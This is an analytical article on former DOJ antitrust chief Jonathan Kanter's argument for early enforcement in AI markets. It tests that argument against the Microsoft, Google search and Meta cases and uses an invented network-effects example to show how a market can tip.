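# Jonathan Kanter's argument from past technology enforcement to early antitrust action in AI

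## What Kanter argued about AI

Jonathan Kanter is an American lawyer who headed the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice from November 2021 to December 2024. Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, limits what companies may do to gain or keep power over a market. The Division shares federal enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It can sue under the Sherman Act of 1890 to stop collusion and monopolization, and under the Clayton Act of 1914 to stop mergers. Under Kanter it had over 800 employees and a yearly budget of more than $300 million, according to *Jonathan Kanter*, his faculty page at the law school of Washington University in St. Louis. Kanter began as an FTC lawyer and spent two decades in private practice before President Biden nominated him. He now teaches at Washington University and Carnegie Mellon, and contributes to the business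 channel CNBC.

While in office, Kanter began to argue that competition authorities should act in artificial intelligence (AI) before a few dominant firms control it. He based much of his case on the history of other industries, including oil, telephones and personal computers. He made the argument in speeches and interviews, usually a few sentences at a time, so it takes some care to establish what it is and which parts of it are his.

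The Sherman and Clayton Acts limit what enforcers can do early. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements such as price-fixing between rivals. Section 2 bans monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by excluding rivals instead of by having a better product. Having a monopoly is lawful in itself. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court exempted firms that owe their position to "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", a passage Kanter has quoted. Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolize, but the government must then prove a dangerous probability of success. Under the Clayton Act, the Division or the FTC can ask a court to block a merger because of its likely effect on future competition. Neither statute allows an enforcer to sue merely because one company looks set to win a market. The enforcer must show an agreement, a practice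 that shuts rivals out, or a merger.

### Network effects and tipping

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the usual example, since a phone is useless if no one else has one. Where network effects are strong, a market with several rivals can tip, meaning that one firm comes to dominate it because that firm's lead in users, data or scale attracts still more of them.

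An invented example shows how a small lead can grow. Two equally good messaging services, A and B, have 52 and 48 users. Every year, all 100 users choose again. Because they want to be where other people are, each service attracts them in proportion to the square of the number it had the year before. In the first year, A's share is therefore 52² / (52² + 48²), or 2,704 / 5,008, which is 54 percent. Repeating the calculation gives the following shares.

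| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 52 | 54 | 58 | 65 | 78 | 93 | 99 |
| Service B | 48 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 22 | 7 | 1 |

The market looks competitive for two years, but by the fifth A has almost won, without ever having the better product. The result depends on the squaring, which represents the network effect. If each service attracted users in proportion to its current size, the split would stay at 52 to 48. If people could easily use both services at once, which economists call multi-homing, A's lead would matter less and the market might never tip.

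### What he said in office

Kanter gave his own account of how platform markets tip in an early 2023 speech in Brussels, which the Justice Department published as *Jonathan Kanter of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks at the Keystone Conference*. Platforms are businesses that stand between groups of users, as an app store does between phone owners and software developers. Kanter said that platforms tend to start out open because they need people to join, and that the advantages of size can then "cause markets to tip in favor of a single, dominant firm".

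Kanter treated tipping as something a dominant firm can help cause, by buying up rivals or keeping them from reaching the size they need. He said that the combined impact of several such acts, each perhaps modest, can be "supercharged by network effects that cause a market to tip". In the invented case above, if A and B start with 50 users each and A signs an exclusive contract that moves one user from B to A, A leads 51 to 49. A year later it leads 52 to 48, and the later counts follow as in the table.

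Kanter's Brussels speech describes the mechanism that he assumes in his later remarks on AI, though the speech itself does not mention AI. In it, he also favored considering a structural remedy, a court order that changes what a firm owns, over a conduct remedy, which changes only how the firm behaves, when a platform has broken the law. His reason was that a dominant platform has many "levers and dials" with which to hurt rivals and keeps its incentive to use them, so a court that leaves the platform in control of them must keep monitoring it.

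Kanter discussed AI at the South by Southwest festival in Austin on 11 March 2023, according to Axios' *DOJ has eyes on AI, antitrust chief tells SXSW crowd* (2023). PYMNTS's *DOJ's Kanter Sets His Eyes On AI* (2023) reports that, at a taping there of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, he said people use the term as if it were a narrow category, "but these are just tools". The Division had hired data scientists to understand them, an effort he called "Project Gretzky" after the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and his line about anticipating where the puck will go. PYMNTS described the project as an AI initiative, while Kanter later described it as a broader study of emerging issues, including the growth of platforms in healthcare. Under both descriptions the project was preparatory, and Kanter announced no case.

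Later in March, Kanter opened a meeting of competition officials from 30 jurisdictions at the Justice Department. In that speech, *Jonathan Kanter Delivers Opening Remarks at the Second Annual Spring Enforcers Summit*, he said he was "incredibly hopeful" about "the pivot to AI." He said new technology would bring new competition as long as enforcers kept up an aggressive posture. In this account, AI was at least as much an opportunity as a threat, since it gave newcomers a chance that incumbents might try to close off.

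A year later, Kanter sounded more worried. In spring 2024 he and Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, took questions at a conference of the Stigler Center, a research center at the University of Chicago. The moderator, Guy Rolnik, asked whether Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were going to take over AI. According to the transcript ProMarket published, Kanter first objected to talking about AI as one technology, since different systems serve different purposes and draw on different data. He then said that if a small number of companies hold the data, "that may become the high water mark for competition", because others will lack the scale and the ingredients to enter. He meant that competition in AI might never be stronger than it was then. He wanted "a significant degree of urgency and attentiveness", with enforcers addressing problems as quickly as they could.

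Earlier in the same conversation, Kanter said he linked AI to older markets because many of the new systems rely on data sets that companies had consolidated in the existing digital economy. By this reasoning, a firm that came to dominate one market may start with an advantage in the next.

Khan began her answer by saying she would echo much of Kanter's, so the two are easy to confuse. On that occasion Khan, not Kanter, spoke of "bottlenecks or choke points", meaning inputs such as chips or cloud computing whose owner can decide who competes. It was also Khan who said the FTC was examining whether partnerships between companies were a way around merger review. She conceded that some bottlenecks may have "organic reasons" behind them and involve no breach of the law. ProMarket's transcript does not show Kanter making that concession in his own answer on AI.

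Kanter made his fullest statement at Stanford on 30 May 2024, at a workshop the Division held with the university. The text was published as *Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks at the Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*. He opened with three past antitrust cases. The government's case against Standard Oil split it into 34 companies, whose descendants include ExxonMobil and Chevron. The breakup of the Bell telephone system produced the forerunners of Verizon and today's AT&T, and made room for the internet industry. The 2001 judgment against Microsoft, he said, "opened up the modern digital economy". From these cases he concluded that antitrust enforcement "at moments of industrial evolution spurs innovation in its wake".

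Kanter then listed his concerns about AI. It needs huge amounts of data and computing power, which favors firms that are already dominant. Network effects may let those firms control the new markets. Companies with power in the digital economy also have a strong incentive to control whatever might disturb it. Kanter said nearly all of this "can" or "may" happen, and he did not say where in AI the network effects lie. A telephone network becomes more useful with each new subscriber, but it is less clear that one person's chatbot improves because a neighbor uses the same one, unless the company learns from both of them.

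Kanter also worried that concentration in AI would hurt the people who supply it as well as the people who use it. Generative AI depends on the work of writers, artists and journalists, and if few companies buy that work, they can push down what they pay for it. Economists call this monopsony, the buyer's counterpart of monopoly. Kanter thought competition between AI developers, together with copyright and other intellectual property law, would keep creators paid.

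The Financial Times interviewed Kanter shortly afterwards, in June. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *US, Antitrust*, he said he was examining the whole chain of inputs for monopoly choke points: computing power, training data, cloud services, engineering talent and the graphics chips on which AI runs. He said again that competition was near its peak and called for urgent action to keep dominant technology companies from controlling the market. He also made a new point about timing, saying that the most significant intervention is sometimes the one that happens in real time, and that acting then has the advantage that enforcers can be less invasive.

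None of these statements accused an AI company of breaking the law. At the Stigler Center, Kanter had separated two questions that he thought people confuse: why society should care about concentrated power, and whether a given company has done something unlawful that a court can remedy. His remarks on AI mostly address the first question.

### After he left

Kanter stepped down on 20 December 2024. He gave no sign of having changed his mind when he discussed AI in public appearances in 2025, though his focus had shifted from the industry as a whole to how one company was entering it.

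In April 2025, Kanter spoke to Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. The Division had by then won two monopolization cases against Google, over search and over the technology for selling online advertisements. Patel suggested that the advertising case might have come too late, with AI already changing the web. Kanter answered that Google is at heart an advertising company and will probably make money from consumer AI in the same way, using much the same infrastructure. Part of the point of winning was therefore to establish that "they can't use these same anticompetitive practices and this playbook in the future", as he says in Patel's *Former DOJ antitrust chief says a Google break up will benefit the internet*. On this argument, a late case may still limit what the same firm can do in the next market, even if it fails to restore the old one.

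He also appeared on the business podcast Prof G Markets in March and October 2025. According to the show's description, he discussed monopoly concerns in AI in the March episode. The producers titled the October episode *Why AI Needs Antitrust Intervention* (2025). That isn't a quotation from Kanter, but it is consistent with what he had said since the spring of 2024.

### The argument in premises

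Together, Kanter's statements amount to an argument with four premises and a conclusion. He did not lay it out this way, and his own words support some steps better than others.

1. A technology market that has tipped is hard to reopen. Kanter came close to stating this in Brussels, where he said that a dominant platform's moat "leaves new entrants scrambling to keep up". That describes the difficulty for a newcomer. In the same speech he recommended structural remedies as a way to revive competition, so the further claim, that courts too will struggle once a market has tipped, is an inference.

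2. Past enforcement opened markets, and its absence let them close. He stated both halves outright, on different occasions. The successes are in the Stanford speech. The failures are in his parting speech of December 2024, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Farewell Address*, where he said that people had "intentionally underenforced the antitrust laws" for decades because they believed monopolies would dissolve by themselves. He was talking about the whole economy, farming included. Carrying the lesson over to AI is an inference, helped along by what he has said about Google.

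3. AI has the features that made earlier markets tip. He named the features at Stanford, always as possibilities. That they are the same ones that tipped earlier markets is an inference from reading the Stanford speech beside the Brussels one.

4. Acting early costs less than acting late. Here the direct support is a brief remark to the Financial Times, and it concerns how invasive the intervention is. Cost in the full sense is an inference.

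The conclusion, that enforcers should act now, he did state, at the Stigler Center and again to the Financial Times.

The claim about cost most needs further support. The invented example shows the intuition behind it, since bringing the two services back to level means moving 4 users after one year but 43 after five. But the example assumes that the market will tip, which an enforcer in year one does not know. Economists and lawyers who favor restraint speak of error costs, weighing the harm of wrongly stopping lawful conduct against the harm of wrongly allowing unlawful conduct. The earlier the case, the thinner the evidence and the greater the risk of punishing a company for something harmless or useful. Kanter did mention error costs in the farewell address, but only as a "guise" under which academics had weakened enforcement. That criticism concerns how people used the idea, and it leaves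 open how sure an official should be before suing a young company.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. The Division would still need an unlawful agreement, exclusionary conduct or a harmful merger to win in court, as Kanter accepted. The premises most directly support early scrutiny, which includes hiring people who understand the technology, examining deals as companies make them and being ready to sue. Kanter did a good deal of that. Stopping AI markets from tipping when there is no unlawful conduct would require new legislation, which he didn't ask for in his remarks on AI.

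The history Kanter told at Stanford includes only government victories, which affects how well it supports his case for early action. Standard Oil had dominated American oil refining for about 30 years when the Supreme Court upheld its breakup in 1911, and the Bell System had run most of the country's telephones for most of a century. These cases show enforcement succeeding very late against firmly established monopolies, so taken alone they suggest that the government can wait and still succeed. Kanter's best answer is probably his point about invasiveness, since both cases required breaking up the company, and customers had lived with the monopoly for decades by then. The Microsoft case fits his argument better because it concerned young technologies that threatened an existing monopoly. His history also leaves out the government's suit against IBM, which ran from 1969 until the Justice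 Department dropped it in 1982.

So the argument makes two claims, that past enforcement opened technology markets and that delay let others close, and evidence for one does little to support the other. To support the first, a historian has to show that the court case opened the market, and that new technology or a rival's better product would not have done so anyway. The second is harder to document because it concerns cases nobody brought. It requires showing that a market closed, that the law and the facts of the time would have supported a suit, and that the suit would have kept the market open. The urgency of the argument depends on this second claim, because even a strong record of successful enforcement gives officials a reason to enforce but not a reason to hurry.

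## The Microsoft case as a precedent

Of the three successes Kanter named at Stanford, the Microsoft case was the only one that concerned software and the one he tied most directly to the present. He said that the 2001 victory opened up the digital economy and "paved the path for the success of today's firms". To judge that claim, it helps to know what Microsoft did, what the courts ordered, and how much changed as a result.

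### Why a browser threatened Windows

An operating system such as Windows controls a computer's hardware. It also supplies routines that other programs can use, so a developer who wants to draw a box on the screen, for example, does not have to write the code for it. Programmers call these routines application programming interfaces, or APIs. Every operating system has its own, so moving a program from Windows to a rival system takes time and money.

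Windows had a strong network effect. Buyers wanted the system with the most programs, and developers wanted to write for the system with the most buyers. Windows had over 95 percent of its market and more than 70,000 programs, according to the D.C. Circuit's 2001 appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*. IBM's competing system, OS/2, had about 2,500 programs at its peak.

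Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and Sun Microsystems' programming technology, Java, worked on several operating systems and offered developers APIs, though neither could run a computer by itself. A program that relied only on Navigator's APIs would run on any machine with Navigator installed. If enough developers had written such programs, buyers could have chosen an operating system on price and quality, and Windows would have lost its protection from competition. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft* (1998) quotes a 1995 warning from Bill Gates to his executives, in which he put Netscape's share of browser use at 70 percent and wrote that its strategy was to "commoditize the underlying operating system".

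The Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998. They alleged that in May 1995 Microsoft had proposed dividing the browser market with Netscape, which refused. Microsoft then tried to cut users off from Netscape's browser, Navigator.

A browser company had two cheap ways to reach people. PC makers could install its browser, or internet providers could include it with their own software. Microsoft's Windows licenses forbade PC makers to remove the icon for its own browser, Internet Explorer, or to change what customers saw when they first turned on the computer. PC makers could still add Netscape's Navigator, but beginners who found two browsers tended to phone for help, and answering those calls was expensive. Many PC makers therefore left Navigator out. Microsoft also gave internet providers a place in Windows if they favored Explorer.

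Microsoft also used the design of Windows. It left Explorer out of the Windows 98 tool for removing programs and mixed browser code into other system files, so that deleting those files would cripple the computer. Christian Wildfeuer, a Microsoft employee, had written in 1997 that it would be "very hard" to gain browser share on the merits of the new Explorer alone.

### The ruling and the settlement

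Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson heard the case over 76 days and in June 2000 ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications. A year later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his central finding, that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its operating-system monopoly, but threw out the break-up. Jackson had refused to hear evidence on disputed facts about the remedy, had explained it in only four paragraphs, and had based it on three violations, of which the appeals court upheld one. The court sent the case to a different judge because Jackson had given journalists secret interviews while it was pending.

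One of the government's defeats on appeal is awkward for Kanter. The government had accused Microsoft of attempting to monopolize the browser market, which was still open when the conduct began. This claim was the closest the case came to stopping a new market from tipping. The D.C. Circuit rejected it because the government had neither defined a browser market nor proved that anything would keep new browsers out. The government had suggested that network effects might do so, but the court required evidence that they probably would, and that the resulting barrier would be high enough to confer monopoly power. Kanter's remark at Stanford that network effects "may" let dominant firms control AI would not come close to meeting that standard.

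The incoming Bush administration settled the case in 2001, according to Fortune's *The Google antitrust case is nothing compared to the 1999 Microsoft case* (2020). The final judgment, in force from 2002, was a conduct remedy that barred Microsoft from repeating its exclusionary practices and set up a technical committee to help monitor compliance. Nine states also secured a clause requiring Microsoft to disclose the protocols Windows uses to communicate with other companies' servers, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025). After extensions, the judgment expired on 12 May 2011.

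### Whether the case opened up the web

At Stanford, Kanter did not explain how the victory helped later companies. The usual explanation is that Microsoft won the browser war and so owned the program most people used to reach the web. It could then have steered them away from Google, much as it had from Netscape, but the case made it hold back. This explanation is right only if Microsoft was willing and able to steer users away from Google, the case stopped it, and Google could not have survived the attempt.

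Senator Richard Blumenthal and the law professor Tim Wu made a similar argument in the New York Times. Quartz's *What the Microsoft antitrust case can teach us about regulating big tech* quotes them as writing that without the case, Google "would have faced an unfair fight against Bing", and Microsoft and Myspace might have supplied the default social network. Blumenthal had an interest in the matter because he had joined the 1998 suit as Connecticut's attorney general. The Bing example is also poor, since Microsoft launched Bing only in 2009, when Google already dominated search.

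A 2007 dispute is better evidence that the case restrained Microsoft. Google complained that the desktop search function in Windows Vista put rival products at a disadvantage. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Joint Status Report on Microsoft’s Compliance* (2007) announced an agreement, joined by 17 states and the District of Columbia, to resolve the complaint. Microsoft's lawyers called the complaint "without merit", IT Business reported, but the company changed Windows anyway. Google wanted more, but the judge would not order it and told Google to take its complaints to the Department, according to InternetNews' *Court Sides With Microsoft in Google Search Rift*.

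This is close to the kind of evidence that would support the explanation, because Google objected to part of Windows and Microsoft changed it under a court's supervision. But the dispute was about searching for files on one's own computer, and Google was by then a large company that hardly needed the help.

The most careful study of the aftermath is Thatchenkery and Katila's *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (2022). It covers a different part of the industry, five markets for the software that companies use behind the scenes. Microsoft had popular products in two of them, developer tools and databases, so the settlement should have mattered more there than in the other three. Thatchenkery and Katila measured how much rival firms' patenting changed between the three years before the 2001 settlement and the three years after. They then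 subtracted the change in the three comparison markets from the change in developer tools and databases. The difference is the effect of the settlement if patenting in all five markets would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

They estimated that rivals in the two affected markets took out about 1.7 times as many patents as they otherwise would have (e^0.53, from a coefficient of 0.53 in a model where effects multiply). The increase came from firms with small market shares, with none among larger rivals. In the same two markets, the share of rivals naming Microsoft as a competitive threat in their annual reports fell from 91 to 66 percent, compared with a fall from 66 to 60 percent elsewhere.

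But profits fell, especially among the small firms that had innovated most, and the number of new entrants did not rise. In *The Antitrust Paradox*, an account of the research, Stanford's entrepreneurship program (STVP) says this may be because Microsoft withdrew its own version of Java, which many of these firms had relied on.

The result supports Kanter's claim that enforcement "spurs innovation in its wake" better than it supports his claim that enforcement lets new competitors enter. With only two affected markets, an unrelated change in databases or developer tools around 2001 could explain part of the result. Nobody can predict what will happen to Google from a study of database software.

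Critics of the remedy point out that it did little for the original victims. In November 1998, a month into the trial, AOL agreed to buy Netscape, and Explorer went on to take nearly the whole browser market. *As Antitrust Case Ends, Microsoft Is Victorious In Defeat* (Hawker and Lande, 2011) reports that Windows still had well over 80 percent of its market when the judgment expired, about the same as in 1998. The economist Carl Shapiro wrote in 2009 that the judgment had stopped the illegal conduct but done "nothing significant to affirmatively restore competition", and that the remedy "has failed".

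These criticisms weaken Kanter's claim less than they seem to. Hawker and Lande, like Shapiro, accept that the judgment stopped Microsoft's exclusionary conduct, and the argument about Google depends only on that. A remedy could leave Windows dominant and still protect web companies. Hawker and Lande also conclude that monopoly power can last for decades even in fast-moving industries, which is close to Kanter's first premise.

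A more serious objection is that Google and the others might have succeeded without the case against Microsoft. Truth on the Market's *Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) notes that Microsoft's share of personal computing devices collapsed once smartphones arrived, and cites former Windows head Steven Sinofsky's view that this disruption came from outside Microsoft's business. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, argues that a technology company's particular competencies limit how far it can expand. Microsoft also made mistakes. In 2000, it had an early system for selling advertisements alongside search results but shut it down after two months, partly for fear of losing other revenue, according to a passage quoted in Pethokoukis's *Why didn’t Microsoft squash Google in the 2000s* (2019).

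The critics are probably right about phones. The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credits the judgment with creating conditions that helped mobile devices and cloud computing develop, but the Department was reviewing its own work, and it is hard to see how restrictions on Windows contracts produced the iPhone. The case's effect on search is less clear. A failed advertising product explains why Microsoft started late, but not why a company that controlled both Windows and the leading browser did so little with them to catch up. Fear of another lawsuit is a plausible explanation, and the Vista episode is consistent with it, but no one has shown that Google would have failed if Microsoft had not had that fear. The case probably restrained Microsoft and may have helped the web companies, which is a much weaker claim than that it "opened up the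 modern digital economy."

### Whether the case was early

The government's 1998 suit against Microsoft came very late relative to the rise of Windows, since the company had by then dominated personal computers for about a decade. The Justice Department had already sued Microsoft in 1994 over its licensing terms and settled.

The government sued fairly promptly, judged by the state of the browser market. A survey taken around the time of the complaint gave Netscape 52 percent of users and Explorer 37, according to InternetNews' *Gates Calls DOJ Action "A Step Backward for America"*. Because Windows 98 was about to ship, the Department asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continued. The trial court combined that request with the full trial, and Windows 98 went on sale the next month with the browser built in. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal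 three years later. It observed that just over six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and that a conduct remedy may achieve little once innovation has made the conduct obsolete.

The government filed while the browser market was still contested but won only after the contest was over. That delay supports Kanter's point about acting in real time better than the victory he celebrated does. If three years from complaint to appeal ruling, which the judges considered quick, was too slow for Netscape, an enforcer who wants to protect an AI company needs to start sooner or obtain temporary orders. But Microsoft in 1998 already had a monopoly and was using it against newcomers, so the precedent supports fast action against a firm in that position, not a suit against an AI developer that is merely ahead.

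Kanter's other two examples, Standard Oil and AT&T, are precedents for breaking up a company, but Microsoft is not. The appeal judges in the Microsoft case explained that a court can often divide a firm that grew by acquiring competitors along existing internal lines, but a firm that grew from within may not have such lines. Standard Oil was a combination of many companies, and AT&T's Bell System had regional operating companies, whereas Microsoft offered to prove that it had a single sales force and a single research organization. The AT&T case does resemble Microsoft's in that the government sued in 1974 partly over the treatment of newcomers such as the long-distance carrier MCI. In *The US Approach to Antitrust Policy in Technology Markets*, the economist Shane Greenstein draws on both cases and sees the strength of American policy in its focus on innovation, which improves when more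 and different suppliers challenge a dominant firm. That is a good reason to open even a long-established monopoly such as AT&T's.

### Nascent competitors and AI

The Microsoft ruling may matter more to AI as legal precedent than as economic history. Microsoft had argued that the government never proved Navigator and Java would have become real rivals to Windows. Judge Jackson had found too little evidence that, without Microsoft's conduct, they would already have brought real competition to the market. The D.C. Circuit held that the government did not need such proof. It had to show only that excluding such products could reasonably contribute to keeping a monopoly, and that Navigator and Java were reasonable threats when Microsoft acted. The judges reasoned that monopolists would otherwise attack newcomers earlier, before anyone could prove what they might have become, and that the law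 should not give them "free reign to squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will".

This rule covers nascent competitors, young firms or technologies that do not yet rival a dominant firm but could come to do so. It removes one of the main obstacles to an early case, the need to prove what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. But the defendant must already have monopoly power, and the court accepted this weaker proof only for deciding whether Microsoft had broken the law. For a break-up, it wanted clearer evidence that the conduct had created or preserved the monopoly. An early case will usually lack that evidence, so the sooner the government sues, the more likely it is to get a conduct remedy, the kind that Shapiro thought had failed, instead of the structural remedy Kanter prefers.

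In her September 2025 speech *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, Kanter's successor, quoted the court's sentence about nascent competitors and applied it to generative AI. She said protecting newcomers is crucial where technology is developing rapidly, and that enforcers should look for conduct that shuts AI companies out of key inputs or ways of reaching customers. Slater served under President Trump and Kanter under President Biden, so the idea has had support in both administrations. Slater wanted timely intervention, but she stressed that antitrust enforcement comes only after illegal conduct, unlike regulation, which sets rules for a whole industry in advance.

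The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had disputed the comparison with Microsoft in testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025. According to ITIF's *Antitrust and AI*, the Microsoft case alleged that a monopolist was trying to stifle the next wave of technology, the internet. None of the current cases against large technology companies alleges the same about AI. The suit against Meta concerned acquisitions more than a decade old, and in the search case the Justice Department itself argued that AI did not constrain Google's monopoly. ITIF added that the big companies were investing heavily in AI. Amazon alone planned to spend $100 billion in 2025, mostly on AI.

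ITIF was right about the complaints, and its point weakens any suggestion that the government was already repeating the Microsoft case. Its other two arguments, about constraint and investment, are less convincing. Microsoft made a version of the constraint argument, saying that the government could not exclude browsers from the operating-system market and also call them a threat to Windows. The judges saw no contradiction, because a product can be too undeveloped to hold down a monopolist's prices today and still be worth protecting for what it may become. The same could be true of AI and search. As for investment, Microsoft spent heavily on Explorer while it was shutting out Netscape. The court found nothing unlawful in the spending, but the spending did not excuse the exclusion.

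Slater's speech also contains a partial reply on the complaints. In September 2025, the judge in the search case ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. He wanted to prevent Google from extending its search dominance into generative AI, although the government had never accused the company of suppressing AI.

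## Search and social media as missed chances

The government sued Microsoft, but too late to help Netscape. The urgency of Kanter's argument depends on a different kind of case, in which enforcers examined a market, decided not to act and later regretted it. Search and social media are the usual examples, although Kanter said less about them than his allies did.

### What Kanter said about acting late

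Kanter made this argument most directly in August 2024, days after a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In PBS's *U.S. v. Google* (2024), interviewer Walter Isaacson asked why enforcers shouldn't wait, since AI might end Google's dominance anyway. Kanter answered that markets with strong network effects can tip, after which rivals find it "exponentially more challenging" to compete. Society is then left, he said, with regulation or, as with Google, "a backward looking remedy that tries to address 15 years" of anticompetitive behavior. He considered this much harder than removing a few small obstacles in real time.

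This expanded on the point about invasiveness Kanter had made to the Financial Times two months earlier. He added the condition that the facts and the law must support early intervention. He didn't say when the government should have acted against Google, or who had failed to act.

He came closer to admitting a failure that same week on *Decoder*, where he said that "we in the government haven't been as aggressive or as proactive" in recent decades, according to Patel's *DOJ antitrust chief is ‘overjoyed’ after Google monopoly verdict*. But he was explaining why his merger cases about airlines and book publishers looked novel, not discussing search. In September he told an audience at Georgetown University that the search case was the first monopolization case the Division had filed and litigated in over 20 years, according to *Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks at the 2024 Georgetown Law*.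 A gap that long could mean that the Division missed cases, or that officials saw few they could win.

On these occasions, Kanter mentioned neither the FTC's earlier inquiry into Google nor its clearance of Facebook's purchases. Other people, not Kanter, claimed that particular chances were missed, and the dates show why.

| | Google search | Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
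| FTC looked and held back | January 2013 | 2012 and 2014 |
| Government sued | October 2020 | December 2020 |
| Trial court ruled | August 2024, against Google | November 2025, for Meta |
| Court ordered a remedy | September 2025 | None |

The Justice Department filed its search suit almost eight years after the FTC ended its inquiry, and the remedy came almost five years after that. Suing sooner would have shortened only the first delay, because the second arose in the courts. Court delays have also got worse. The Microsoft case went from complaint to appeal ruling in three years, while the search case has lasted more than six without an appeal ruling.

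### Google search

The FTC opened its inquiry into Google in 2011. In August 2012 its lawyers advised the commissioners to sue over three practices. Google had copied reviews and other material from specialist sites such as Yelp, made it hard for advertisers to run the same campaign on rival search engines, and signed contracts that kept websites from showing rivals' results and advertisements. The lawyers did not recommend suing over the most publicized complaint, that Google ranked its own services above competitors'. The agency's economists advised against suing at all. The lawyers' advice became public in 2015, when the FTC mistakenly released part of their memo to the Wall Street Journal.

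The commissioners closed the ranking inquiry unanimously in January 2013. They concluded that Google's changes to its results page, even those that hurt competitors, could plausibly have improved the product for users. Google promised to change the first two practices, and the commissioners brought no case over the website contracts.

The FTC's decision not to sue Google in 2013 is the best candidate for a missed chance in search, but it has two weaknesses. First, Judge Amit Mehta, who tried the Justice Department's 2020 case against Google, found that the company handled 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020. The market had tipped before the FTC began looking, so a suit in 2013 would have been early only for search on phones, which was still growing. Second, the contracts that worried the FTC's lawyers were mainly with websites, while the 2020 suit challenged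 contracts that made Google the default search engine in browsers and on phones. A 2013 suit would therefore have focused on different contracts, though it might have made Google more careful about the default ones.

Patel notes that Google was paying Apple $20 billion a year for default placement. Kanter described to him how the ingredients of a search monopoly reinforce one another. Default placement brings in queries, and data on those queries and the links people click is used to improve the results. A better engine with more users earns more from advertising, and that money pays for the next round of default contracts. A rival without the defaults gets too few queries to improve at the same rate.

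But Google might have kept most of its users without the contracts. Mehta himself called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Microsoft could not have paid Apple enough to make Bing its default search engine. Patel also pointed out that European authorities had required companies to offer users a choice of search engine, and that people kept choosing Google. Kanter declined to say what he had learned from that. Users may simply prefer Google, or they may have been given the choice after Google's lead in data had made the alternatives worse. The second explanation would support Kanter, but the European results alone can't show which is correct.

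In private practice, Kanter had represented Microsoft and Yelp, both of which had complained about Google to enforcers. Soon after the Senate confirmed him in November 2021, Google asked the Justice Department to consider recusing him from its cases. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats accused the company of trying to bully regulators. The Department kept Kanter off Google matters until early 2023, when it cleared him to oversee them. The dispute has little bearing on the search ruling, because the Department had filed that suit under President Trump's attorney general, William Barr, a year before Kanter arrived, and a judge decided it on the trial evidence. There is more reason for caution about Kanter's general account of Google, since he had argued against the company for paying clients before he joined the Department. When Patel raised Google's complaint that the ruling would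 mostly help Microsoft, Kanter called it "ridiculous" and pointed to the smaller competitors discussed at trial.

Mehta's remedy, in September 2025, disappointed those who wanted a break-up. He rejected the Department's proposal to make Google sell its Chrome browser, its Android phone system or both. Besides ordering Google to share data, he restricted exclusive contracts and made Google supply search results to rivals, with a technical committee to help supervise. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, discussed Mehta's reasons in the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026). One was a line of Supreme Court decisions urging judges to be modest about remedies and keep them in proportion to the harm.

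Generative AI had played no part in the complaint or the liability proceedings, but by the remedy hearings Mehta thought it might let competitors challenge Google more effectively than anyone had expected. This made him cautious about imposing a bolder remedy, although his order also covered AI.

Kanter had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. He told Patel that remedies must fit markets "where they are today, not where they were 15 years ago", and named AI as the most important change. But he thought a new technology made enforcement more necessary, because a monopolist has a strong incentive to stifle it or turn it to the monopoly's advantage.

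Delay probably hurt the government in this case, because a judge choosing a remedy in 2018 could not have cited chatbots as a reason for restraint. But if Mehta was right about AI, a new technology was starting to reopen a market that had been closed for over a decade, which weakens the claim that tipped markets stay closed.

Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, a practice Mehta allowed (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the suit say Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google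 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the separate advertising case, another judge also declined to break up the company. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the two agencies' record in seeking break-ups of major technology companies at no wins and three losses.

### Instagram, WhatsApp and the Meta ruling

The third loss was against Meta, where the chance to act early is much easier to identify. Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed in April 2012 to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion. The FTC cleared the deal that August after a review, and in 2014 it also let Facebook buy the messaging service WhatsApp. The FTC could have challenged either purchase under the Clayton Act without proving that Facebook was a monopolist, and the remedy would have been simple because the companies were still separate.

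The agency also had unusually frank emails as evidence. As Kovacic described them to the Technology Policy Institute, Facebook's finance chief asked why the company should pay so much for a tiny business. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied that Instagram would complement Facebook, but also that Instagram's owners would soon realize they could become a rival, and that fighting them off later would cost more. Kovacic said he would like to know why the agency let the deal go through.

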